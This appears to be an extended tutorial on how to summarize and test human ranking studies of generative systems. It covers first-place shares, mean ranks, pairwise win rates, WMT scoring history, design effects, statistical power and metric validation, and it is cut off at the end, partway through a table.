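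The order of 3D-ReGen and CAST depends on the summary used. 3D-ReGen has the larger first-place share, 4.0% to 3.3%, but CAST has the better mean rank, 4.15 to 4.34. The shares correspond to 12 and 10 first places out of 300, a difference of only two rankings, while the mean rank uses all 300 rankings for both systems. The first-place share can also leave out much of a system's performance. VIGA came first only twice, but its pairwise win rate is almost the same as 3D-ReGen's.

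### Counting judgments or counting cases

A paper can also use "first-place share" for a figure calculated from scores instead of rankings. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ECT, its system for editing photographs from written instructions, with three other editors. Participants scored each result from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the instruction, how well it preserved the rest of the picture and how good it looked. The researchers averaged each editor's scores for each picture, then counted how many pictures each editor won by having the highest average.

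ECT's "first-place shares" were 38.6% for following the instruction, 33.8% for preservation and 34.0% for appearance. Jiang and colleagues state in an appendix that these are case-level win rates, not shares of participants' votes. HARMONY's 67.0% is a share of individual rankings, so readers can't compare it with ECT's 38.6%, even after adjusting for the different number of rivals.

The gap between the two calculations can be large. Suppose five raters compare A and B on ten items, and A wins 3 to 2 on every item. A's share of the judgments is 60% (30 of 50), but its case-level win rate is 100%. The two calculations can also produce different winners. If A wins 5 to 0 on four items and loses 2 to 3 on the other six, it has 64% of the judgments but wins only 40% of the items.

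A case-level win rate also depends on how many people rate each item. Suppose that 60% of all potential raters prefer A on every item. A should then win about 60% of the items with one rater per item, about 68% with five, and about 85% with 25. The share of people who prefer A is the same in each case, but a larger group is more likely to have the same majority as the population.

Averaging scores can produce a different winner from a majority vote. If two raters give A a 3 and B a 4, and a third gives A a 5 and B a 1, then A wins the item by 3.67 to 3.00 although two of the three raters prefer B. This can be a sensible result if the third rater noticed a serious fault in B.

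Working case by case made sense for Jiang and colleagues because their participants rated different numbers of pictures. A simple count of judgments would have given more weight to the pictures with more ratings. Researchers can avoid this and keep the margins by calculating each system's share of the judgments on each item, then averaging the shares across items.

HARMONY's 67.0% can't be a case-level win rate, because a win rate over 20 rooms must be a multiple of 5%. Its case-level win rate is unknown. If the 300 rankings were spread evenly, with 15 per room, HARMONY could have come first most often in all 20 rooms, or in only nine, losing the other eleven by 8 votes to 7.

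### What happens when a similar system enters

Vote splitting can change the winner as well as the size of the lead. If raters prefer B to A by 60 to 40, adding a near copy of B can leave A with 40% of first places and B and the copy with 30% each. A now leads, although 60% of raters still prefer B to A.

This result violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding a third option should not change how people choose between the first two. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a version of this principle, because its predicted result between A and B depends only on their two strengths. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. Each system's chance of being chosen first is proportional to its strength, second place is then filled in the same way from the remaining systems, and so on. The ratio between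 A's and B's chances of coming first therefore stays the same whichever other systems are included.

In the example, A has strength 40, while B and its copy have strength 60 each. The Plackett–Luce model predicts first-place shares of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, but the real shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The prediction is wrong because the model has only one strength per item, which can't represent the fact that B and its copy appeal to the same people.

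HARMONY's results show a milder mismatch. If the strengths in the table also determined first places, VIGA should have come first in about 15 of the 300 rankings, but it came first in two. VIGA's positions vary less than those of its closest rivals, CAST and 3D-ReGen, so it does about as well as 3D-ReGen on average but rarely comes first. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the individual rankings would give somewhat different strengths, but the model would still have only one number per system to describe both its average position and how often it comes first.

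The mean rank handles the near copy better. If the raters who prefer A put the other two below it in either order, and the rest put A last, A's mean rank is 2.2 and B's is 1.9, so B stays ahead. But adding a different system can distort the mean rank. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B, and the researchers add a slightly worse version of B. If everyone places it directly below B, three raters rank the systems A, B, worse B, and the other two rank them B, worse B, A. B then has the better mean rank, 1.6 to A's 1.8, although most raters still prefer A. A laboratory that enters several versions of its own system can therefore both lower its first-place share and improve its mean rank.

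The pairwise win rate between A and B is the same in both examples, so it is the safest basis for a claim about two particular systems. A first-place share is also safe if it is more than half, because the system must then beat every rival in more than half of the judgments, and vote splitting can't have created its win. HARMONY easily meets this condition, but ECT came first on only 38.6% of the pictures for following instructions, compared with 30.4% for TurboEdit. TurboEdit would win a direct comparison if it beat ECT on nearly two thirds of the pictures that the other two editors won.

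### Preferences that go in a circle

Even the pairwise win rates may fail to produce an order. Suppose three raters rank three systems as follows:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Each rater is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a *preference cycle*. No single score per system can represent it, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Every system has a first-place share of 33%, a mean rank of 2 and the same Bradley–Terry strength. From these summaries, raters appear to have no preference between any two systems, although each pair has a two-to-one majority.

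Cycles turn up in real data. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual contest between translation systems since 2006 and has published the human judgments. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, reanalysed the 2010 contest for translation from English to Czech. Their table of pairwise results contains a cycle:

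| Winner | Loser | Winner preferred (%) | Loser preferred (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEDIN | ONLINEB | 39.3 | 32.1 | 28.6 |
| ONLINEB | CU-TECTO | 55.8 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| CU-TECTO | UEDIN | 44.2 | 36.0 | 19.8 |

Raters compared each pair fewer than a hundred times, on different sentences, and two of the three margins are only six or seven votes. The cycle may therefore reflect too few judgments rather than a genuine division of opinion. Either way, researchers should show the pairwise results instead of forcing the systems into an order. HARMONY can't be part of a cycle, because it beats every rival, but the five systems behind it could be, since the published totals don't give their results against one another.

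### Ties and points

If raters can declare a tie, researchers have to decide how much a tie counts. The scores of two English–Czech systems in the 2010 contest, CU-BOJAR and PC-TRANS, show how much this decision can matter. The first two rows below are published scores, and the other two follow from them.

| Treatment of ties | CU-BOJAR (%) | PC-TRANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count a tie as a success | 65.6 | 62.1 |
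| Count only outright wins | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| Drop ties | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| Count a tie as half a win | 55.3 | 55.8 |

CU-BOJAR tied in about a fifth of its comparisons and PC-TRANS in about an eighth. Counting ties as successes therefore helps CU-BOJAR, and counting only wins helps PC-TRANS. Bojar and colleagues suggest that PC-TRANS tied less often because its output was noticeably different from that of other systems. They recommend dropping ties, which removes both biases and leaves the two systems nearly equal.

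Dropping ties can exaggerate a small difference. If raters call 90 of 100 comparisons a tie and prefer A in 8 of the other 10, A's win rate is 80% when ties are dropped but 53% when each tie counts as half a win. Reporting the numbers of wins, losses and ties is best because readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

In a full ranking, giving tied systems the average of the positions they occupy is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win. Two systems that share second and third place both get 2.5, and the formula that links mean rank to pairwise win rate still works. If two systems tie for first place, each should get half a first-place finish, so that the first-place shares still add up to 100%.

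Some studies give points for each position, such as 5, 3, 2 and 1 for four systems, and report the totals. Any such scheme depends on a judgment about how much each position is worth. In this example, moving from second to first is worth two points, while every other step is worth one. A first-place share is the extreme case, with points of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a mean rank is equivalent to evenly spaced points of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

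The choice of points can decide which system wins. Suppose ten raters rank four systems. X comes first six times and last four times, while Y comes second every time. If first to fourth place earn 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, X wins by 34 points to 30. If they earn 4, 3, 2 and 1, Y wins by 30 to 28. Researchers who use unequally spaced points should explain why first place deserves the bonus and fix the scale before they see the rankings. If they have no reason for the bonus, the mean rank is easier to defend.

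### How the WMT contest changed its scoring

The WMT organizers worked on these problems for several years. As many as 25 systems entered a single contest, but each rater saw only five translations of a sentence at a time. The organizers split each ranking of five into ten two-way comparisons and combined these into one overall ranking. A system's score could therefore depend on which rivals it happened to be compared with.

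Until 2011, the official score was

(wins + ties) ÷ (wins + ties + losses).

The organizers described this as how often raters judged a system "better than or equal to any other system". Bojar and colleagues pointed out that the phrase could mean either the share of two-way comparisons that a system won or tied, which was the correct reading, or the share of five-way rankings in which no other system beat it. For CU-BOJAR, the two readings give 65.6% and 32.3%. Without credit for ties, they give 45.0% and 13.6%. Among the six systems in their comparison, ONLINEB scored highest on both measures when ties counted, PC-TRANS had the most outright wins in two-way comparisons, and CU-TECTO was most often the sole winner of a five-way ranking.

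Bojar and colleagues also objected that the organizers counted comparisons with human translations when scoring the systems. The organizers had hidden the human translations among the machine ones to catch careless raters. Raters nearly always preferred the human translation, so being compared with it more often lowered a system's score. In the English–German contest, systems with more of these comparisons did tend to score worse (a correlation of −0.43). Over all the language pairs the correlation was only −0.11, so this flaw in the method was not a major cause of wrong results.

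Lopez (2012) showed in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* that any strong opponent could cause the same kind of bad luck. In a small example with four systems, A always beats B, C and D, B always beats C and D, and C always beats D. The order is clear, but judges compare some pairs more often than others.

| System | Wins | Losses | Official score | Average over opponents |
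|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2 (one each against C and D) | 3 (all against A) | 40% | 67% |
| C | 2 (both against D) | 2 (one each against A and B) | 50% | 33% |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% |

B beat C in their only meeting, but the official score ranks C higher because B had to play A three times. Dropping ties would not change this, since there are none.

Lopez proposed choosing the order that contradicts the fewest votes. If 50 raters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A, an order that puts B above A gets a penalty of five votes, the difference between the two counts. Over 25 contests from 2010 and 2011, the best orders had a total penalty of 396 votes, compared with 1,140 for the official scores and 979 for the version that Bojar and colleagues recommended.

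The low total is not independent evidence that the new orders were right, since the method minimizes this number. The 2011 English–Czech contest is stronger evidence. CU-MARECEK beat every other system in direct comparisons, but both the official score and the one without ties put it third. Lopez found that 16 of the 25 contests contained cycles, so no order could match all of their pairwise results. All but one of the nine contests without cycles had eight systems or fewer. Lopez suggested that the organizers reconsider whether to publish a complete order.

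In 2012 the organizers stopped counting comparisons with human translations. By 2013 they had also adopted a score called Expected Wins. They calculated a system's wins ÷ (wins + losses) separately against each opponent and averaged the results, so every opponent had equal weight however often the two systems were compared. The last column of the table above shows this score, which restores the correct order in Lopez's example. The organizers also began to group systems that the data couldn't separate, which addressed much of Lopez's objection to complete orders.

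Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) were still dissatisfied with dropping ties, because two systems that raters nearly always call equal should end up close together. In *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, they adapted TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each system, an estimate of its ability and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. After each comparison, it raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's. The change is large if the result was unexpected and small if the estimates were already fairly certain. A tie between a strong system and a weak one moves their estimates closer together.

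TrueSkill can also select which systems raters should compare next. It prioritises close matches, since another win for the best system over the worst adds little information.

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested the methods by using them to predict held-back judgments as wins, losses or ties. With 400 comparisons by researchers to learn from, TrueSkill was right 48.4% of the time and Expected Wins 46.0%. With 6,400, the figures were 49.7% and 49.5%. Even always predicting the most common result for each pair of systems would have reached only 52.5%. TrueSkill selected the comparisons it learned from, while Expected Wins used a random sample, so some of TrueSkill's early advantage may come from better data instead of a better formula.

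The organizers ran a similar test on the 2014 results. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) reports an accuracy of 48.2% for TrueSkill and 48.0% for Expected Wins, and the organizers adopted TrueSkill. The two methods ranked the systems identically for eight of the ten language pairs. In the other two, they disagreed only about systems that the organizers already treated as tied. The average pairwise win rate is therefore good enough for most purposes when every pair of systems has been compared many times, and it is much easier to explain. Models such as TrueSkill or Bradley–Terry are more useful when judgments are scarce or some pairs have hardly been compared.

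### Which summary suits which claim

| Claim | Summary to use | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| People pick A most often from this set | First-place share of judgments | The full list of competitors |
| People prefer A to B | Pairwise win rate of A against B | The number of ties |
| A generally does well against these rivals | Mean rank or average pairwise win rate | How often A came in each position |
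| A wins on most items | Case-level win rate | Raters per item, and how they combined the answers |
| A is the best of many systems that raters saw in different combinations | Average pairwise win rate or Bradley–Terry strength | The result for every pair, including any cycles |
| Users will hardly notice the difference between A and B | Share of ties | Wins for each side |

Researchers can support nearly all of these claims by publishing two tables. The first shows how many times each system finished in each position, which lets readers calculate first-place shares, mean ranks and scores under any points system. The second shows how many times each system beat each of the others, which lets readers calculate pairwise win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths and check for cycles. To calculate a case-level win rate, readers also need the results for each case. For six systems, as in the HARMONY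 study, both tables would fit on half a page.

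## How certain a reported share is

A different group of raters or set of items would have produced a different first-place share. Ioannou and Maddock (2024) argue in *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer* that user studies should report the statistical significance of their results and be repeatable by other researchers. Readers can use HARMONY's published percentages to calculate rough confidence intervals and significance tests.

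### Chance and the simple interval

If raters ranked k systems at random, each system would come first in about 1/k of the judgments, or 33.3% for the three systems in the motion-capture study. HARMONY's 67.0% is four times its chance level of 16.7%, while CAST-L's 63.3% is a little under twice its own. A share above chance shows only that raters were not choosing at random.

The usual 95% interval for a share p based on n judgments is p plus or minus

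margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With p = 0.67 and n = 300, the margin is 5.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 62% to 72%. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share, which is the share they would get from an unlimited number of similar judgments.

The formula fails for very small shares. VIGA came first in 2 of 300 rankings, and the formula gives an interval of −0.3% to 1.6%, although a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software offers, is 0.2% to 2.4%.

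Mean ranks need a similar calculation. The margin is the spread after the ± sign in HARMONY's table, divided by √300 and multiplied by 1.96. SAM3D's spread of 1.60 gives a margin of 0.18 around its mean rank of 3.26, and Gen3DSR's 3.34 is well inside that range.

### Why the simple interval is too narrow

The 300 rankings came from a small group of volunteers who all ranked the same 20 rooms, but the formula treats the rankings as independent, as if each came from a different person ranking a different room. A volunteer who cares most about sharp textures will apply that preference to all 20 rooms, so their twentieth ranking adds less information than a ranking from someone new.

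Statisticians describe this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which repetition reduces the useful number of judgments. If each rater gives m judgments, and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of ρ,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If each rater makes 20 judgments, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 among them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 300 rankings then carry as much information as about 103 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 9.

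Even a correlation of 0.1 implies noticeable differences between volunteers. For a share of 67%, individual volunteers' rates of putting HARMONY first typically differ from the average by about 15 points. One volunteer might choose it for 52% of rooms and another for 82%.

Rankings of the same room are also correlated, because if HARMONY did especially well on one bedroom, most volunteers probably noticed. With about 15 rankings per room, this adds 14 times the room correlation to the design effect.

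| Assumed correlation within a rater | Assumed correlation within a room | Design effect | Equivalent independent rankings | 95% interval for HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 62–72% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.9 | 103 | 58–76% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 70 | 56–78% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 39 | 52–82% |

The real correlations are unknown because Sun and colleagues published only totals. HARMONY's share stays above half in every row, so its win looks safe, but the 67.0% figure is much less certain than its decimal place suggests.

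The design effect can also help the researchers decide how to collect more rankings. Suppose they could collect 600, and that only the rater correlation of 0.1 mattered. Asking the same 15 people to rank 40 rooms each would be equivalent to about 122 independent rankings, while asking 30 people to rank 20 rooms each would be equivalent to about 207. If the room correlation were larger than the rater correlation, adding rooms would help more.

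### Resampling and mixed-effects models

Researchers who have the individual rankings don't need to assume a correlation. They can use *resampling*, also called the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing from the data already collected. To resample by rater in a study with 15 raters:

1. Draw 15 raters at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
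2. Take every ranking by each rater drawn, and calculate the first-place share.
3. Do this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares.

Resampling whole raters keeps each person's 20 rankings together, so the interval widens if people have different tastes. Resampling single rankings would separate them and give roughly the original margin of 5 points.

What to resample depends on the claim. Resampling raters shows how far the share might move if other people ranked the same 20 rooms, and resampling rooms shows how far it might move if the same people ranked other rooms. A claim about new people and new rooms requires resampling both at once. With only 15 raters, the interval will probably still be somewhat too narrow, because a group that small is unlikely to include the full range of tastes.

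The same draws can produce intervals for mean ranks, pairwise win rates or the gap between two systems. To compare two systems, researchers should calculate the gap within each draw instead of checking whether the systems' separate intervals overlap, because those intervals can overlap even when one system is reliably ahead.

A *mixed-effects model* estimates the differences between raters and between items directly. For the chance p that a particular rater puts HARMONY first for a particular room, a simple version is

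ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + r + t,

where a describes the average rater and room, r is the rater's leaning towards or away from HARMONY, and t is the room's. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. If a is 0.71, an average rater chooses HARMONY for 67% of average rooms. A rater with r = 0.7 chooses it for about 80%, and one with r = −0.7 for about 50%.

The software estimates how widely r and t vary and uses this to calculate the uncertainty in a. The model works well even when raters judged different numbers of items, and researchers can add a term to test whether HARMONY does better on synthetic rooms than on photographs. But it assumes that leanings follow a bell curve, which would be wrong if raters fell into two opposing camps. Resampling doesn't make this assumption and is easier to explain, so it is the better default for a simple study in which every rater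 judges every item.

### Testing whether one system is ahead

Two gaps in HARMONY's table show how much the certainty of a result can vary within one study. The percentages imply that HARMONY came first 201 times, SAM3D 41 times and Gen3DSR 34 times. Two systems can be compared on first places by counting only the judgments that one of them won, then calculating how unlikely such an uneven split would be if each were equally likely to win.

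Of the 75 judgments that went to either SAM3D or Gen3DSR, SAM3D won 41 (55%). If the two were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur about 49% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when it is below 5%. The result therefore doesn't establish which of the two systems ranks second and which ranks third. The test also overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the judgments as independent. With a design effect of 2.9, the result is equivalent to a split of about 14 to 12 among independent votes.

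HARMONY won 201 of the 242 judgments that went to it or SAM3D. The p-value is far below one in a million, even after the same correction. Sun and colleagues can be confident that these volunteers put HARMONY first more often, but have no basis for ranking SAM3D above Gen3DSR by first-place share.

Ignoring the repetition can produce p-values that are far too small. *AnyStyle* (Kaleta, Świrta et al., 2026) compared its system for restyling 3D scenes with a rival called Styl3R. Forty people each compared 20 sets of images and rated which system had applied the style better, from 1 for one system to 5 for the other. The reported p-values were about 10⁻⁴⁰ from a t-test and 10⁻³⁵ from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ratings by their distance from the neutral score of 3.

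With one average per person, the smallest p-value an exact Wilcoxon test could give is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Kaleta and colleagues must therefore have entered the 800 answers as if they were independent. Their conclusion probably still holds, because the t-test result corresponds to an average about 14 standard errors from neutral, and a design effect of 2.9 would reduce that to about 8. That is still overwhelming evidence that these raters preferred AnyStyle. In a closer comparison, the same mistake could make a doubtful result appear significant.

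An easy way to avoid this is to reduce each rater's answers to one number, such as the average rating or the number of first places for A minus the number for B, and run the test on those numbers. This accounts for multiple answers from the same rater but not multiple answers about the same item, so it supports a claim about other people judging the same items.

The *AnyStyle* participants also rated how easily they could recognize the original content in each system's images. The researchers ran no statistical test on these ratings because the results looked comparable. But a study too small to detect a real difference can produce both a small observed gap and a large p-value, so neither shows that two systems are equal. Researchers can support a claim of equality by deciding how large a gap would matter and showing that the whole confidence interval for the difference stays below that size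 in either direction.

Pang and colleagues are more cautious in the motion-capture study. They report no significance test and call their percentages "descriptive summaries of repeated judgments by the same 18 participants". That description is accurate, although resampling by rater would have given readers more information.

### How many judgments a study needs

A study's *power* is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means missing one real difference in five. The table shows how many two-way judgments a study needs to reach 80% power if raters truly prefer A to B by a given margin.

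| True preference for A | Independent judgments | With a design effect of 2.9 | Raters needed at 20 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 14,200 | about 710 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 2,270 | about 115 |
| 60% | about 190 | about 560 | about 28 |
| 70% | about 47 | about 135 | about 7 |

Halving the gap between two methods roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it, so a small study can confirm a large advantage but is unlikely to separate close rivals. If raters really favored SAM3D over Gen3DSR in 55% of the judgments won by either method, a study with 75 such judgments would have only about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant difference.

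Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With 75 independent judgments, SAM3D would need at least 47 wins, or 63%, to reach significance. If its true win rate were 55%, every significant result in its favour would overstate its advantage. When papers report only their significant comparisons, the published gaps therefore tend to be too large.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons between a new system and its best rival from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Raters saw 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments and more than 200 in only 18%. About a third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each item received, so readers could not calculate their statistical power.

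*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated how likely human evaluations of automatic summaries are to detect a difference between two systems. It measured differences in ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a reference summary's words that a system's summary contains. When two systems differed by 1 to 2 points, a study of 100 summaries had about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and a study of 500 had about a 50% chance. Recent studies had typically used 50 to 100 summaries, which gave an 80% chance only if the systems were more than 5 points apart. For images, Otani and colleagues needed more than 500 captions before the order of their systems became stable.

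Some differences are too small to be worth measuring with human judgments. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice for generated text, cites an estimate by Wei and Jia that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point translation scale takes 10,000 judgments from perfect raters. It also cites a survey by van der Lee and colleagues, in which only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis of whether their results were significant.

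Researchers should choose the smallest difference that would matter and calculate the sample size needed to detect it before recruiting raters. A pilot can give a rough estimate of how correlated each rater's judgments are. If the required study is too expensive, researchers can still report an interval and say that the order of systems with similar shares is unknown.

### Several rivals and several criteria

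At a 5% significance threshold, an average of one test in 20 gives a false alarm when no real differences exist. A researcher who compares a new system with five rivals on three criteria runs 15 tests. If the tests were independent and the new system were no different from its rivals, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. The actual chance is somewhat lower because the same raters answer all the questions, but it is still far above 5%.

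The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 15 p-values must be below 0.33% to count as significant. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 15, the next with 5% ÷ 14 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.35% and 2%. Under Bonferroni, only the first is significant. Under Holm's method, the second is too, because 0.35% is below 5% ÷ 14, or 0.36%, but the third is not.

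Neither method helps if researchers test many criteria and report only the ones that worked. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers with human evaluations of long generated texts and found that the criteria varied widely across studies, with some consistency among papers on the same kind of task. A reader who sees results for "coherence" and "relevance" therefore can't tell whether the researchers also asked about correctness but didn't report it. Researchers could remove this doubt by stating the main comparison in advance, but van der Lee and colleagues found that only 13% of papers stated their hypotheses explicitly, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*.

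The same problem arises less obviously with HARMONY's runner-up, SAM3D. Nobody predicted that it would come second, and choosing two systems to compare because of where they finished is a way of searching through the results. Even a p-value of 4% for the gap between them would therefore have been weak evidence.

### Checking whether the numbers are possible

Readers can check with a calculator whether some published percentages are possible. A first-place count must be a whole number, so a given number of judgments allows only certain percentages. Nick Brown and James Heathers based the *GRIM test* on this idea. It checks whether a reported average is possible for the stated sample size.

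A reader can check a reported share by multiplying the percentage by the number of judgments, taking the whole numbers on either side, and converting them back to percentages. HARMONY's volunteers should have produced 320 rankings, and 67.0% of 320 is 214.4. But 214 first places would round to 66.9% and 215 to 67.2%, so no whole number gives 67.0%.

The same is true of four of the other five first-place shares in the table. But 300 rankings is the only total between 280 and 320 that fits all six first-place shares, and it also fits all six Top-2 figures.

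One volunteer's missing response would explain the mismatch, so the shares may still be correct. In a separate check, the mean ranks add up to 21.00, as they should, since the ranks from 1 to 6 sum to 21.

The motion-capture study's figures are fully consistent with its stated 360 rankings. Its shares correspond to 228, 71 and 61 first places, which add up to 360. Multiplying the three mean ranks by 360 and rounding gives totals of 551, 814 and 795. These add up to 2,160, as they should for 360 rankings of three systems.

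No figure can fail this check with 1,000 or more judgments, because every percentage with one decimal place is then possible. The check also doesn't apply to weighted shares or to averages of shares calculated separately for each item. When a figure fails, it makes sense to ask the researchers about exclusions and missing answers.

### What disagreement between raters means

Raters can agree often without agreeing about the items. In the HARMONY study, if volunteers chose winners in the published proportions without looking at the room, two of them would still name the same winner about 48% of the time, mostly because both would often pick HARMONY. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

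kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two volunteers actually named the same winner for 60% of rooms, kappa would be (0.60 − 0.48) ÷ 0.52, or about 0.23. Kappa can be this low even when the first-place share is 67%, because it measures whether people chose HARMONY for the same rooms, not how often they chose it overall.

*Kendall's W* is a common measure of agreement among full rankings. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every system has the same mean rank. HARMONY's published mean ranks give a W of about 0.33 across all 300 rankings. This figure pools different raters and different rooms, so volunteers looking at the same room may have agreed more closely. Checking this would require the individual rankings.

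Low agreement can have two different causes. In one study, every rater might be unsure and choose A 60% of the time, more or less at random. In another, 60% of raters might always choose A and 40% always choose B. In both studies, A's share is 60%, two raters agree 52% of the time, and kappa is zero.

The first study's share is more certain, however. With 15 raters and 20 items, it has a margin of error of about 6 points. In the second study, each person's 20 answers repeat a single opinion, so there are only 15 independent judgments and the margin is about 25 points. If people are unsure, as in the first study, A and B are probably close in quality. But if they are divided, as in the second, a product that offers only A will disappoint 40% of its users.

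Researchers can tell the two cases apart by using the repeated items that Bylinskii and colleagues suggest. Divided raters would give the same answer both times, while unsure raters would do so only about 52% of the time. If raters contradict themselves, clearer instructions or easier comparisons may help. If they are consistent but disagree with one another, researchers should look for groups with different tastes and report each group's share. Adding raters will then measure the split more precisely without removing it.

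No single value of kappa or alpha separates good studies from bad ones. Otani and colleagues point to a study of generated text in which agreement on coherence was only 0.14. Low agreement may also be due more to the items than to the raters, as with the difficult prompts in their own study.

### Repeating a study

The most direct way to check whether a result is stable is to repeat the study. In 2023, Belz and colleagues tried to assess whether earlier human evaluations of language systems could be reproduced, and concluded that this assessment was impossible. Their paper's title lists the obstacles as "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

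Help from the original researchers can make a study easier to repeat. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a team repeated a human evaluation of software that detects translation errors and thanked the two original researchers for their assistance. If others can repeat a study only with private help, its published description is incomplete.

ReproNLP, a project in which different teams repeat published human evaluations, has produced at least one encouraging result for rankings. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. Raters ranked three explanations for each of 40 inputs, one reference and two model-generated, by how well they covered the important points. The results varied slightly from the original but supported its main conclusions. Loakman and Lin also reanalysed the first study's raw results,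 which they could not have done with only its averages.

A repeated study would probably give a different share, because both studies contain chance variation. If HARMONY's margin is 9 points, a second study of the same size could easily differ from the first by up to 13 points, so a new share of 56% would be compatible with the original 67%. The order of close rivals is even less stable. If SAM3D's true share of the judgments that go to either it or Gen3DSR is 55%, Gen3DSR would still come out ahead in about one in five new sets of 75 such judgments.

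Significance is also a poor test of whether a repetition succeeded. If a study finds a p-value of exactly 5% and its measured difference equals the true difference, an identical study has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance again. Comparing the size of the difference in the two studies and calculating an interval for the change is more informative.

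## Testing an automatic metric against human rankings

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, paid listeners $1,060 for 3,180 comparisons, while their best metric scored 5,520 transcriptions for an estimated $2. Researchers can check in five steps whether such a cheap metric prefers the same outputs as people do:

1. Collect the human results without showing raters the metric's scores.
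2. Run the metric on the outputs that the raters saw.
3. Decide whether the metric has to rank whole systems or single outputs.
4. Calculate the agreement at that level.
5. Compare the result with how well the raters agree with one another.

Raters who see a metric's verdict may just accept it, so a test of the metric needs rankings made without it. In *Automating Multi-View Quality Assessment of 3D Annotation Layouts*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model that grades how text labels are arranged around 3D objects. Twelve people ranked three arrangements of each of ten objects without help, and their order matched the model's exactly in 80.8% of cases. Another twelve started from the model's order and left it unchanged in 87.5% of cases. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but only the 80.8% figure measures independent agreement.

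The second step is easy to get wrong. SAM3D and CAST don't reconstruct a room's background, so Sun and colleagues gave them HARMONY's background before calculating N-CLIP and photometric loss. If the volunteers saw these two systems' results without that background, they ranked different pictures from the ones used to calculate the metrics.

Whether a metric needs to agree with human rankings at the system level or the item level depends on how people will use it. A developer choosing between two systems needs system-level agreement. A program that generates four images and shows the user the best one needs item-level agreement, which is harder to achieve because there is no averaging to cancel out the metric's mistakes. Suppose system A's output is better than B's on every item, but the metric has only a 60% chance of scoring A higher on each one. Over 101 items, it has about a 98% chance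 of scoring A higher on most of them, provided its mistakes are independent. If the metric penalizes something harmless that A always does, adding more items won't correct that bias.

The last step is to set a realistic target, since no metric can match people perfectly when they disagree with one another. Yang and colleagues had three people score every arrangement and measured the reliability of the scores, which would be 1 if they contained no random error. It was 0.599 for a single rater and 0.818 for the average of all three. Even a perfect metric can be expected to reach a correlation of only roughly the square root of the reliability, or about 0.77 against one rater and 0.90 against the average. A metric with a correlation of 0.75 would therefore be close to the limit against one rater but could still improve against the average.

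### Three measures of agreement

*Spearman's rho* compares the positions of k systems in two orderings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (k × (k² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two positions. *Kendall's tau* compares the systems two at a time. If C is the number of pairs that both orderings put the same way round and D is the number they put in opposite order,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D).

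Both measures are 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones, and they average about 0 for random ones. Rho squares the differences in rank, so one large misplacement lowers it more than several small ones.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the easiest of the three to explain:

pairwise accuracy = C ÷ (C + D).

Guessing orders 50% of the pairs correctly on average. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so a tau of 0.6 means that the metric ordered 80% of the pairs correctly.

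### The two HARMONY metrics

The volunteers' mean ranks and the two metrics give the following orders:

| System | Volunteers | Photometric loss | N-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONY | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAM3D | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gen3DSR | 3 | 2 | 6 |
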